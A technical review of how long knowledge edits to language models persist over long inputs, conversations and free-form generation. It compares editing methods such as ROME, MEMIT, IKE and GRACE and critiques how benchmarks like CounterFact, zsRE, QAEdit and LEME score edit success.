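# How long knowledge edits last in long texts and multi-turn conversations

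## What a knowledge edit is and how its persistence is measured

A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes a language model give a new answer to one factual question while leaving its other answers alone. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and most of the facts they state come from their weights, the numbers set during training. Facts go out of date, and training data contain mistakes. An edit can take seconds, while retraining is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of one model, LLaMA, at more than $2.4 million and 21 days on 2,048 processors.

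The usual notation breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, write an edit as (s, r, o → o′), where the subject and relation stay fixed and the object changes. For example, if the subject is the Eiffel Tower and the relation is "is located in the city of", an edit could change the object from Paris to Rome. Researchers like to test with false facts such as this because a model that answers "Rome" is very unlikely to have learned that in training.

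An edit should affect more than one sentence, but not much more. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. A rewording of the question and a question about which country the tower stands in are both in scope, but a question about the Louvre is not.

Most tests of editing ask the model about the edited fact straight away. People who use an edited model may instead ask after pasting in a report or twenty messages into a chat, or they may request an essay in which the fact comes up on the third page. Here, persistence means whether the model still gives the new answer in such cases, and a reversion is a return to the old answer after the edit had worked. The editing literature also uses similar terms for things other than persistence over long inputs. For example, the "edit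 retention rate" of Hartvigsen and colleagues measures whether early edits survive later edits to the same model.

### New facts in the weights

The simplest weight edit is fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement until the model completes it with "Rome". This works, but it tends to change related facts too, so the model may also place the Louvre in Rome. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The new answer became more likely than the old one in every case, but the model's score on similar subjects that should have stayed the same fell from 78% to 40%.

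The same paper introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one matrix in one layer of a transformer, the design behind these models. A transformer holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's state separately. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks there look up facts about the subject.

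ROME therefore treats one feed-forward matrix as a lookup table that maps keys to values. The key in our example is the internal state at the subject's last token, "Tower", averaged over several short random texts placed before the name. (The paper's main text describes 50 of these prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but its implementation notes describe 20, each 5 or 10 tokens long.) Meng and colleagues use gradient descent to find the value, a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when the layer outputs it. A small change to the matrix then makes it map the key to this value.

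The algebra shows what happens when the key is a little off. Write W for the old matrix, k₀ for the stored key, v₀ for the new value, and C for a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. For an input whose actual key is k, the edited matrix puts out

Wk + g · (v₀ − Wk₀), where g = (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀).

The number g is the fraction of the correction that the layer adds. It equals 1 when k matches the stored key exactly. If g drops to 0.6, the layer adds only 60% of the correction toward Rome, and the model may still output Paris.

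Text before the subject changes k, because attention has already mixed earlier tokens into the state at "Tower". Averaging over prefixes is meant to account for some of this change, but the prefixes are at most ten tokens long, so the method was not fitted to subjects that appear after several pages. Meng and colleagues computed C from Wikipedia articles run through the model at up to its full input length, so the edit protects the layer's behaviour on long text, even though the new fact's key comes from short text. When they added ten prefixes of 50 tokens, the overall score rose only from 89.2 to 89.3, but that score comes from short prompts and could not have shown much benefit in long texts.

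Text after a mention of the subject cannot change the key computed at that mention, because tokens draw only on what precedes them. If the question repeats "Eiffel Tower", the model computes a new key there, which depends on all the preceding text. If the question says only "it", the lookup happened at the earlier mention, and attention has to carry the result forward.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for thousands of facts together and spreads each edit over several consecutive layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the edits one by one. MEMIT's keys, like ROME's, are averages over random prefixes, so the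 same concern about long inputs applies. Both are locate-then-edit methods, as is the later AlphaEdit, which filters each weight change so that it disturbs stored facts less.

### New facts in the prompt

A prompt edit states the new fact in the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest version, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. In-context knowledge editing (IKE) adds worked examples of three types: some restate the new fact, some reword the question before giving the new answer, and some show a neighbouring fact that should not change. IKE uses a nearest-neighbour search to pick examples similar to the current case, as *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

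Prompt edits sometimes fail even when no other text separates the edit from the question. Zhang and colleagues measured 66% edit success for the "Imagine that" version on zsRE, a standard question set, using a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They suspect the failures come from a conflict between the fact in the prompt and the one in the weights. IKE does much better when little or no text comes between the edit and the question. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports a score above 0.99 for it on the same question set and a closely related model.

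Distance can also make a stated fact harder to use, because the fact shares the model's attention with everything else in the input. Each attention unit scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose the token "Rome" scores 5 points above every token of unrelated text. With 100 unrelated tokens, "Rome" gets about 60% of the weight; with 10,000, it gets about 1.5%. To keep the same share, it would need a lead that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models have many attention units, and some may separate relevant from irrelevant tokens far more sharply than this, so a distant fact could fade in this way but won't necessarily.

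### New facts in a separate store

Memory-based editors store edits outside the model's original weights and determine for each input whether one applies. They can get this wrong when the input is long.

SERAC, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, keeps a list of edits in plain text. A small classifier estimates the probability that the input falls within the scope of each edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. The standard version of the classifier compresses the whole input into one vector and compares it with a vector for the edit. The training examples that Mitchell and colleagues show are single questions and claims. A question at the end of a long document differs from these, and the document may well move the input's vector away from the edit's.

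GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues) places the gate inside the model. It saves the hidden state that the edited question produced at a chosen layer, together with a radius. When a new input's state falls within that radius, GRACE substitutes a learned replacement; otherwise the original computation runs unchanged. In models that generate text, GRACE makes the replacement only at the last token of the prompt. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one feed-forward matrix and edits the copy. It sends an input through the copy when the two matrices' responses to it differ by enough, with the cut-off set by the smallest such difference among the edits already stored.

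Gates can fail even without added text. Wang and colleagues found that after a single edit to a Llama 2 model, GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited question but 0.36 on rewordings of it, while WISE scored 0.98 and 0.92. Ma and colleagues found that SERAC gave the new answer to 97.9% of the paraphrases supplied with a standard benchmark but to 1.4% of questions recast as fill-in-the-blank sentences. When SERAC's gate misses a question, the edit has no effect, whereas a ROME edit still applies part of its correction when the key matches poorly.

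### What the usual tests read

Editing papers report four main scores, though their names vary. Efficacy, or reliability, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the exact question edited. The paraphrase score, or generalization, measures whether it does so when the question is reworded. Locality, or specificity, measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The strict definition in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires output identical to the unedited model's. Portability measures whether the model gets the consequences of an edit right, such as which country the tower is in if it is now in Rome. Zhang and colleagues found portability well below edit success for most methods, with ROME at 97% edit success and 55% portability on one set of recent facts.

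The criterion for success also differs between benchmarks. On CounterFact, the set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built, an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives "Rome" 2% and "Paris" 1% passes, though it would probably write neither. zsRE is stricter because the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. Both tests score a few tokens after a one-sentence prompt. Some evaluations also use teacher forcing, which feeds in the correct answer token by token so that the model's own mistakes never accumulate. CounterFact includes a test on longer generated text, but it compares the text's overall vocabulary with that of reference articles and does not check whether the model writes that the tower is in Rome.

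Ma and colleagues let the model write freely. They count a success if the new answer appears anywhere in the output and a reversion if the old one does. For IKE on fill-in-the-blank questions, the success rate was 97.8% and the reversion rate was 16.8%. These add up to more than 100%, so some outputs must have contained both answers, which the success rate alone would not show.

### Four distances

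"A long context" can mean several things, and they strain an edit in different ways.

The simplest test places text, such as a report or an article, before a question about the Eiffel Tower. This text shifts the key that a weight edit relies on and the representation that a gate inspects. Its content matters as well as its length, since a passage about the tower may bring back what the model learned about Paris. Ma and colleagues used passages about the subject but deleted the old answer from them, because otherwise the model could have copied "Paris" from the text.

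Turns before the question add the structure of a conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. If one of those replies gave the old answer, "Paris", the edit has to overcome the influence of that text as well as the old association in the weights.

Text the model has already written is harder to control because the tester does not choose it. In an essay about European landmarks, each sentence becomes input for the next, so if the model reverts to Paris once, that can affect the paragraphs that follow. GRACE's correction stays at the last token of the prompt, so it gets farther from the text being written as the essay grows.

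The amount of text between a stated fact and its use can be measured only when the fact appears at a definite place in the input, as it does in a prompt edit but not in a weight edit. This gap can be very different from the total input length. If the fact is at the top of a 10,000-token prompt and the question is at the end, the gap is nearly 10,000 tokens. Repeating the fact just before the question almost eliminates the gap, even though the input is no shorter. A study that reports only the total length therefore omits the number that matters most for a prompt edit.

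### The retention ratio and its control

The standard scores do not vary distance, so persistence needs a measure of its own. The retention ratio is edit success at a given distance divided by edit success at distance zero:

R(d) = S(d) / S(0).

If an editor succeeds on 95% of questions asked immediately and 76% of those asked after 8,000 tokens of filler, its retention ratio at that distance is 0.80. An editor that drops from 40% to 38% has a higher ratio, 0.95, but is far worse at both distances, so the ratio means little without the initial success rate, S(0).

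The calculation should include only edits that worked at distance zero. Suppose 60 of 100 edits work at first. After the filler, 45 of those still work, and so do 9 of the 40 that had failed, perhaps because the longer input happened to shift the model toward the new answer. Counting all 54 working edits gives 54/60, or 0.90, but only 45 of the original 60 survived, which is 0.75. When the model samples its answers at random, some edits will pass the first test by luck and would fail a second one even with no filler. Testing each edit several times at distance zero removes most of this error.

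Even a clean ratio combines the loss of the edit with the general decline in accuracy that long inputs can cause in any model, edited or not. To separate the two, a control test gives the unedited model the same questions after the same filler, with Paris as the correct answer. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, its ratio is also 0.80, and the first editor above has lost nothing beyond the general effect of length. Dividing the edited model's ratio by the unedited model's gives a corrected figure, assuming that length reduces old and new answers by the same factor. That assumption may not hold, so the raw rates belong next to the corrected figure. Counting how often the unedited model answers "Rome" also shows how much apparent success the filler produces by itself.

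Prompt edits need a different comparison. Removing the edit also removes the statement from the prompt, so the model answers from its weights, and the result doesn't measure how well it reads a sentence 8,000 tokens back. A better control states a fact that has no old answer, such as the city of an invented tower, at the same place in the prompt. If the model recalls that fact but not the edited answer, Rome, then interference from the old answer, Paris, is a more likely cause than a failure to read that far back.

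The control also depends on the model having known the old answer. Ma and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 2 chat model for the original answers in CounterFact. It gave 31.8% of them with the bare prompt and 57.0% when they added instructions and examples. So for many benchmark facts, the model has no firmly learned old answer to revert to, and an edit may look durable for that reason. They ran this check only on short prompts, not on the long passages and dialogues they used with the edited models, so their results cannot show how much of the decline in those settings comes from length alone.

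## What an edited model writes after giving the new answer

An edit can fail within a few words. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, then add in the next sentence that it is really in Paris. Most published success rates could not reflect this failure, because the tests stopped once the output was as long as the correct answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such testing habits matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Google searches (Natural Questions), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The new answers are true, unlike those in CounterFact. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong before editing, and they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

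They tested six editors on Llama 2 7B chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE, FT-M and MEND. FT-M is a version of fine-tuning that trains only on the answer's tokens, and MEND uses a separately trained network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a weight change.

On Llama 2, edit success across six editing methods averaged 96.8% in earlier tests, but 38.5% when the model wrote freely and a second language model graded the result. In the free-writing test, FT-M, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on 55% to 61% of edits, MEND on 33.3%, WISE on 21.6% and GRACE on 1.2%. Harder questions explain little of the drop, because it also appears on older benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

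### Four choices in the test

Earlier tests usually prompt the model with only the exact question used for the edit. Yang and colleagues put "Please answer the question:" before it and labeled the question and answer "Q:" and "A:".

The next choice is teacher forcing, in which the test replaces each wrong word with the correct one before the model predicts the next. In their example, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The model first predicts "Beyoncé", but the test supplies "BC", and the model then correctly predicts "Jean". It next predicts "is", which the test replaces with "and", and the model gets "Toby" and "Gad" right. If each word counts as one token, three of the five tokens match, so the edit scores 60%. In free generation the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which should score zero.

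Even an unedited model can get substantial credit for the new answers under teacher forcing. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 chat model questions from zsRE and checked for the new answers. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without.

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output, since the test ends where the correct answer ends. A test without teacher forcing can still cut the output at that length, so the stopping point is a separate choice. The matching rule is also a separate choice, and it may give partial credit for each matching token or require the whole answer to be right.

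Yang and colleagues varied these choices on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. In the table of their results, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are edit success in percent.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
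| Let the model continue from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, the last change lowers scores the most, by about 18 to 23 points. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing as the worst fault in earlier tests, but they count the leaked length as part of it. When the two are separated, the leaked length distorts scores more than teacher forcing does for these three editors. The effect is larger without the instruction. FT-M then stays at 100% when the model continues from its own words, but falls to 20.2% when the model also has to stop by itself.

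GRACE fails differently. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to wrong text after a correct answer. That explanation fits the results for the bare question, where success drops from 99.2% to 30.1% when the model generates until it stops on its own. But with the instruction, GRACE scores 0.3% even when answers are cut to length, so the model almost never begins with the new answer. The added words probably shift the hidden state too far for GRACE's gate to open.

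### Running on and taking it back

Some of the extra text is harmless. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Other extra text contradicts the new answer. One model was edited to answer "April 1st" when asked when April Fools' Day ends, but it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

If the truncated answer counts as distance zero, the retention ratio over the text that follows is about 0.7 for FT-M and ROME, 0.75 for MEMIT and 0.22 for WISE. The comparison does not show how often the unedited Llama 3 keeps writing after an answer it knows, so some of the loss may come from behavior the model had before editing.

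This test also covers very little text. Its stopping signals include a full stop and a line break, so the grader often sees no more than one sentence. A model that would retract its answer in the second sentence can still pass.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, looked for such retractions. In one case they used AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, to change Qwen 2.5 7B's answer about where cricket was created from England to Australia. Asked to think step by step, the edited model began "Cricket was created in Australia." It then wrote that "it was actually created in England" and concluded the same.

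Suppose a test prompts a model with "Cricket was created in" and keeps only one word of output, because the correct answer is one word long. The model writes "Australia" and gets a perfect score. It gets the same score under teacher forcing, which checks only that word, and it also passes if free generation stops at the first full stop. Only a test that lets the model finish writing would show that it later returns to England.

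Li, Zhang and colleagues counted these cases only among edits where the model had stated the new answer when asked directly. They called an edit self-refuting if, in any of several responses, the model asserted the new answer, then explicitly denied it and never returned to it. On direct questions to Llama 3.1 8B, 4.1% to 29.3% of edits were self-refuting, depending on the editing method. The researchers then added prompts that offered both answers and asked the model to describe the subject. Counting both kinds of prompt, the rate on one set of questions was 24.2% for MEMIT, 29.4% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA. Because an edit counts as self-refuting after one such response, a single response is less likely to contain a retraction than these rates suggest.

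Testing with false facts probably makes the problem look worse. When the edits were real changes, such as a new head of government, MEMIT's rate on the same model was 6.3% and AlphaEdit's was 5.4%. But the models had seen many of these changes in training, so the edits often had less to change. On Qwen, AlphaEdit's rate was nearly the same for false facts (30.8%) and real ones (30.1%).

Li, Zhang and colleagues also took unedited models and forced their responses to begin "The answer is", followed by the new answer. Qwen then contradicted that answer in up to 95.6% of cases. When the prompt included an invented news story explaining how the fact had changed, the figure was 6.6%. The experiment supports the claim that starting with the new answer does not stop a model from contradicting it later. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that overwriting isolated facts is flawed in principle,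 whichever algorithm is used. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the rates on the same model were around 30%, so their edits evidently change more than the opening words.

The same paper introduces CODE, an editor that trains the model to answer without the story as it would with the story in its prompt. On the questions where MEMIT's rate was 24.2%, CODE's was 6.5%.

### Training a model on its own answers

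Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, trace the gap to how editing methods train the model. These methods make the new answer more likely after text the model didn't write, often just the question. In free generation, the answer has to follow the model's own words, which may already include several sentences of reasoning about Paris. They add a second stage, consolidation, which trains the model on text it has generated.

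The first stage is a cautious form of fine-tuning that changes only feed-forward matrices in five layers (the 7th to the 11th in Llama 3 8B). The training text is a chain of reasoning that the model wrote itself, with the new answer placed at the end. For each token, the method compares the probability under the current weights with the probability before the edit:

r = p_current(token | preceding text) / p_before(token | preceding text).

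Training raises the average of min(r, 1.6), where r is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The method therefore stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a factor of 1.6, for example from 1% to 1.6%. This limit protects the rest of the model, but it also helps explain why the first stage achieves little alone.

The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight answers to each edited question, and a set of rules scores them. Each answer gets 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.15 for having no extra material, 0.1 for reasoning that agrees with the final answer, and 0.05 for the right format. Its advantage is its score minus the average of the eight. If two answers score 1 and six score 0.3, the average is 0.475, so the advantages are 0.525 and −0.175. Training then makes the first two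 answers more likely and the other six less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

Li, Wang and colleagues also applied this second stage to other editors. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on zsRE as percentages, with GPT-4.1 grading complete answers.

| Starting model | Edit success before | After | Reworded questions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
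| Unedited | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 62.9 | 15.5 | 52.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 | 14.0 | 38.7 |

With their own first stage, the final figures were 73.5% and 63.1%. On CounterFact, the first stage alone reached 3.3%, and both stages together reached 67.1%. But on zsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.6% before any editing to 30.2% after both stages.

Poor expression of the new fact is only part of the reason for the low starting scores. Li, Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, which can wreck it. When Yang and colleagues did this to Llama 3 with QAEdit questions, FT-M's success rate fell from 56.0% for single edits to 22.9%, and MEMIT's fell from 64.9% to zero.

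Consolidation cannot repair that kind of damage. A run of AlphaEdit edits on Qwen 2.5 7B left edit success at 0.0% and cut the model's score on C-Eval, a general exam, from 79.5% to 23.0%. Consolidation changed neither figure, probably because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all eight answers are equally bad, every advantage is zero and the answers provide no training signal.

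Training without the reward for consistent reasoning lowered success on CounterFact from 67.1% to 51.6%. In one response, a model trained this way reasoned that the football coach Fernando Santos was Portuguese. Its final answer gave the new fact, the United States, followed by a "Correction" back to Portugal. If the reward checks only that the new answer appears, training on free generation can teach a model to state that answer and then retract it.

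### Lost facts, bad stopping or strict grading

Strict grading explains little of the drop when the answers are short. When answers were cut to length and the prompt included the instruction, ROME scored 78.9% with the language-model judge and 78.3% with exact matching. The largest difference between the two grading methods for any editor was about three points.

Longer answers are harder to grade. Gu and colleagues object that most correct answers have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read as many as 512. In their tests, AlphaEdit scored 78.0% by exact match and 84.4% with a judge, while RLEdit, which uses a trained network to produce its weight changes, scored 72.5% by exact match and only 58.9% with a judge. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik also found, in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, that the choice of metric can change which editor ranks first. Differences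 of this size make close rankings unreliable, but they are much smaller than the drop from 96.8% to 38.5%.

The standard for rejecting an answer is partly a matter of taste. *EtCon* tells the judge to fail an answer that the model goes on to call incorrect, and few users would disagree. Writing Röntgen's name three times is a milder fault. Yang and colleagues give examples of repetition, irrelevant additions and errors but don't count each kind, so the share of failures that would mislead a reader is unknown.

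ROME's edits to Llama 3 failed 44% of the time when the model chose where to end its answer, and 21% of the time when the answer was cut to length. About half of the failures therefore came from something going wrong after the answer. At most 21% of the edits lost the fact, because some correct answers may open with a phrase such as "The prize went to" and lose their key words in the cut.

The consolidation results also suggest that many failed edits left some trace of the new answer in the weights, since the same training raised FT-M by 46 points and the unedited model by 2. This evidence is weak, however, because GRPO can reward the new answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If an edit made the model give the new answer even occasionally, the training could reinforce it and produce the rest of the gain.

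A correct first sentence also doesn't show that the new fact has replaced the old one. Gu and colleagues found that edited models that could write the new answer often failed to pick it from a list that also contained the old one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited with locate-then-edit methods tended to give the new answer even when the test question negated the one used for the edit.

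## Whole articles written by edited models

An edited model may give its new answer in a single sentence but not keep to it through a paragraph. It may also keep the new answer but get other facts about the subject wrong. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of both problems in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*. In their protocol, LEME, an edited model writes short articles, which are scored on the new fact, on facts that should have stayed the same, and on writing quality.

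### Two articles for each edit

For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gets two requests. One is for an article about the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other is for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, that covers its city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The model writes each article without seeing the other. The requests list these properties without their values, so the model must supply "Rome" or "Paris" itself.

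Rosati and colleagues chose the second subject by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the entity with the most links to both the edit's subject and the old answer. This makes the second article a hard test, since much of what a model has learned about the Champ de Mars links it to Paris. They built 3,867 pairs of requests from CounterFact and 3,522 from zSRE.

### How people and models graded the articles

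LEME rates articles on five qualities. Edit consistency is whether the main article treats the new fact as true and the related article avoids contradicting it. Factual consistency is whether most other known facts remain correct. Internal consistency is whether the articles avoid contradictions, both within each one and between the two. Topicality is whether each article stays on its subject, and naturalness is whether the text reads like human writing. Several of these apply to each article separately, so there are nine questions, each answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

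The human survey used 12 CounterFact edits and three sources of text: Llama 2 7B chat without an edit, the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers, who wrote articles as if each edit were true. Eight computer science students gave 648 ratings and scored the human articles highest. The ROME articles came close to the human ones on edit consistency, internal consistency and topicality, but the unedited model scored higher than ROME on almost every measure except edit consistency and topicality.

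That was too little data to train an automatic grader, so the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same questions about articles from 100 other edits, which produced 7,164 ratings. They used these ratings to train a separate copy of DeBERTaV3, a small language model, for each question. When they added half of the human ratings to the training data, the graders matched the other half exactly 53% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. They trained the final graders on all the human ratings, which left none for testing.

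In a separate exercise, four of the researchers read articles paired with single claims and marked whether each article supported the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The claim could be the new fact, the old fact or another true fact, such as the year the tower opened. They had to choose "contradicts" even if the contradiction was slight. An article that puts the tower in Rome and later in Paris therefore contradicts the claim about Rome, while it could get any of the middle scores on the 7-point scale. They labeled 726 pairs, and a classifier trained on some of them gave the right label for 85% of the rest.

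### How often the new fact appears

The main experiment used 100 CounterFact edits and 100 zSRE questions. Each zSRE question had two edits, one to a false answer and one to the true answer, which brought the total across both datasets to 300 edits. The table gives the graders' mean scores for Llama 2 7B chat.

| Editor | New fact, main article | New fact, related article | Other facts, main article | Other facts, related article | Topicality | Naturalness |
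|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Rosati and colleagues report that ROME's articles scored 5.4 ± 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well they support the new fact. If 2.6 is a standard deviation, it is almost as large as it can be, because scores between 1 and 7 with a mean of 5.4 cannot have a standard deviation above √(1.6 × 4.4), or about 2.65. Roughly 73% of the articles must then have scored close to 7 and nearly all the rest close to 1, so the mean does not describe a typical article. The same calculation puts about 62% of IKE's articles and 20% of the unedited model's close to 7.

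ROME edits failed in about a quarter of the articles, although ROME passed 97% of the usual short tests on the same data. The gap was much wider on GPT-J, where ROME's mean score of 2.8 corresponds to success in about 30% of articles, compared with roughly 90% of short tests.

The new fact had less effect on the related article. On Llama 2 chat, ROME raised the main article's score by 3.2 points but the related article's by only 1.5, even though the related article only has to avoid a contradiction. An article that never mentions where the tower stands can pass or get a middling score, which probably explains why unedited GPT-J scored 3.5 on related articles and 1.3 on main ones.

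The gain may be smaller partly because ROME's correction takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, and an article about the Champ de Mars can place the park in Paris before it mentions the tower. IKE keeps the new fact in the prompt throughout but did no better on related articles, so the model's ability to work out the fact's consequences probably matters too. GPT-4 with the new fact in its prompt scored 5.1 on related articles and 5.2 on main ones.

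Scores also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table is again for Llama 2 chat. The first number in each cell is the score for the new fact in the main article, and the second is the score for other facts.

| Editor | CounterFact | zSRE, false answers | zSRE, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 4.0 | 2.8 / 3.2 | 2.8 / 3.2 |
| IKE | 2.5 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 2.9 | 6.5 / 3.5 |
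| Fine-tuning | 5.9 / 1.5 | 3.7 / 2.1 | 5.7 / 2.6 |
| ROME | 5.6 / 1.4 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 2.4 |
| MEMIT | 5.5 / 1.6 | 4.8 / 1.8 | 5.9 / 2.5 |

IKE mostly failed on CounterFact, whose new answers are deliberately unlikely, while ROME did about equally well on all three sets. For this model, editing the weights with ROME was a better way to get an implausible fact into an article than putting it in the prompt with IKE, though the prompt worked better for true facts.

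Some of these figures look unreliable. The unedited model's scores are identical for true and false zSRE answers on all nine measures, although the statements to check are different. The researchers may have graded those articles only once. Llama 2 chat already gave the new answer in 58% of the true edits, so its real starting score there is probably above 2.8 and the gains from editing are probably smaller than they look. GPT-4's scores on CounterFact are also identical to its scores on the false zSRE answers, which suggests a copying error.

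### Factual drift

The main side effect LEME found was factual drift, which means changes to true facts that the edit was not meant to touch. On CounterFact, ROME cut the score for other facts in the main article from 4.0 to 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. According to the claim-by-claim classifier, articles by models edited with ROME or MEMIT also contradicted more true statements than articles by the unedited model or by models with other kinds of edit.

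The survey question exaggerates the problem because it penalizes editing methods that carry a new fact through to its consequences. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its country should be Italy, but the instructions tell raters to mark down an article that says so because the old facts place the tower in France. The instructions also use the same sentence, which puts the Champ de Mars in Paris, as a bad example of edit consistency and a good example of factual consistency.

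This explains only part of the drop. On zSRE questions with false answers, IKE and ROME scored about the same for expressing the new fact (5.4 and 5.3), but IKE lost 0.3 points on other facts while ROME lost 1.3. The human writers also treated the edits as true and kept more of the other facts than ROME did, though they could see the correct values as they wrote.

IKE and MEND appear just as safe for other facts on CounterFact, but this is because their edits had little effect. MEND kept the full 4.0 points for other facts but scored only 1.6 for the new one, so most of its edits hardly showed up in the articles.

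Drift is plausible with ROME because the edited layer adds the same correction whether a sentence about the Eiffel Tower goes on to name its city or its architect. This correction may displace other information about the tower. Standard locality tests tend to miss this because they use prompts about other subjects, such as the Louvre. ROME and MEMIT scored 94% and 96% on locality for CounterFact, but articles written by the same edited model got most other facts about the edited subject wrong.

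### What short tests predict

Short tests are poor predictors of how an article will turn out. Edit consistency had a rank correlation of 0.10 with short-test edit success, 0.13 with generalization, and 0.17 with each of locality and portability. (A correlation of 1 means the two measures rank the edits identically, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For factual and internal consistency, all correlations with the short tests were between −0.08 and 0.05.

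Noisy grading doesn't lower correlations enough to explain why these are so small. If agreement among the human raters on edit consistency (0.55, where 1 is perfect) fairly measures the noise, correcting for it raises a correlation of 0.10 only to about 0.13. A better explanation for ROME and MEMIT on Llama 2 chat is that nearly all their edits passed the short test, so the test couldn't separate good articles from bad ones.

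The two kinds of test can even rank the same editing method in opposite ways. On Llama 2 chat, fine-tuning passed 31% of short CounterFact tests, the lowest rate of any weight edit, but had the highest score for the new fact in articles, 5.9. Its low naturalness score, 3.6, may explain the difference. One fine-tuned model described the British politician Tony Benn as a "Bostonian" born in Boston "to Boston and Boston". Repetition like this adds evidence for the new fact but makes the article unreadable.

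Rosati and colleagues also checked the automatic scores that Meng and colleagues had proposed for longer text. The score that compares vocabulary with reference articles had a correlation of only 0.06 with ratings of factual consistency. N-gram entropy, which measures how varied the word sequences are, had a correlation of −0.57 with naturalness, so more varied text tended to seem less natural.

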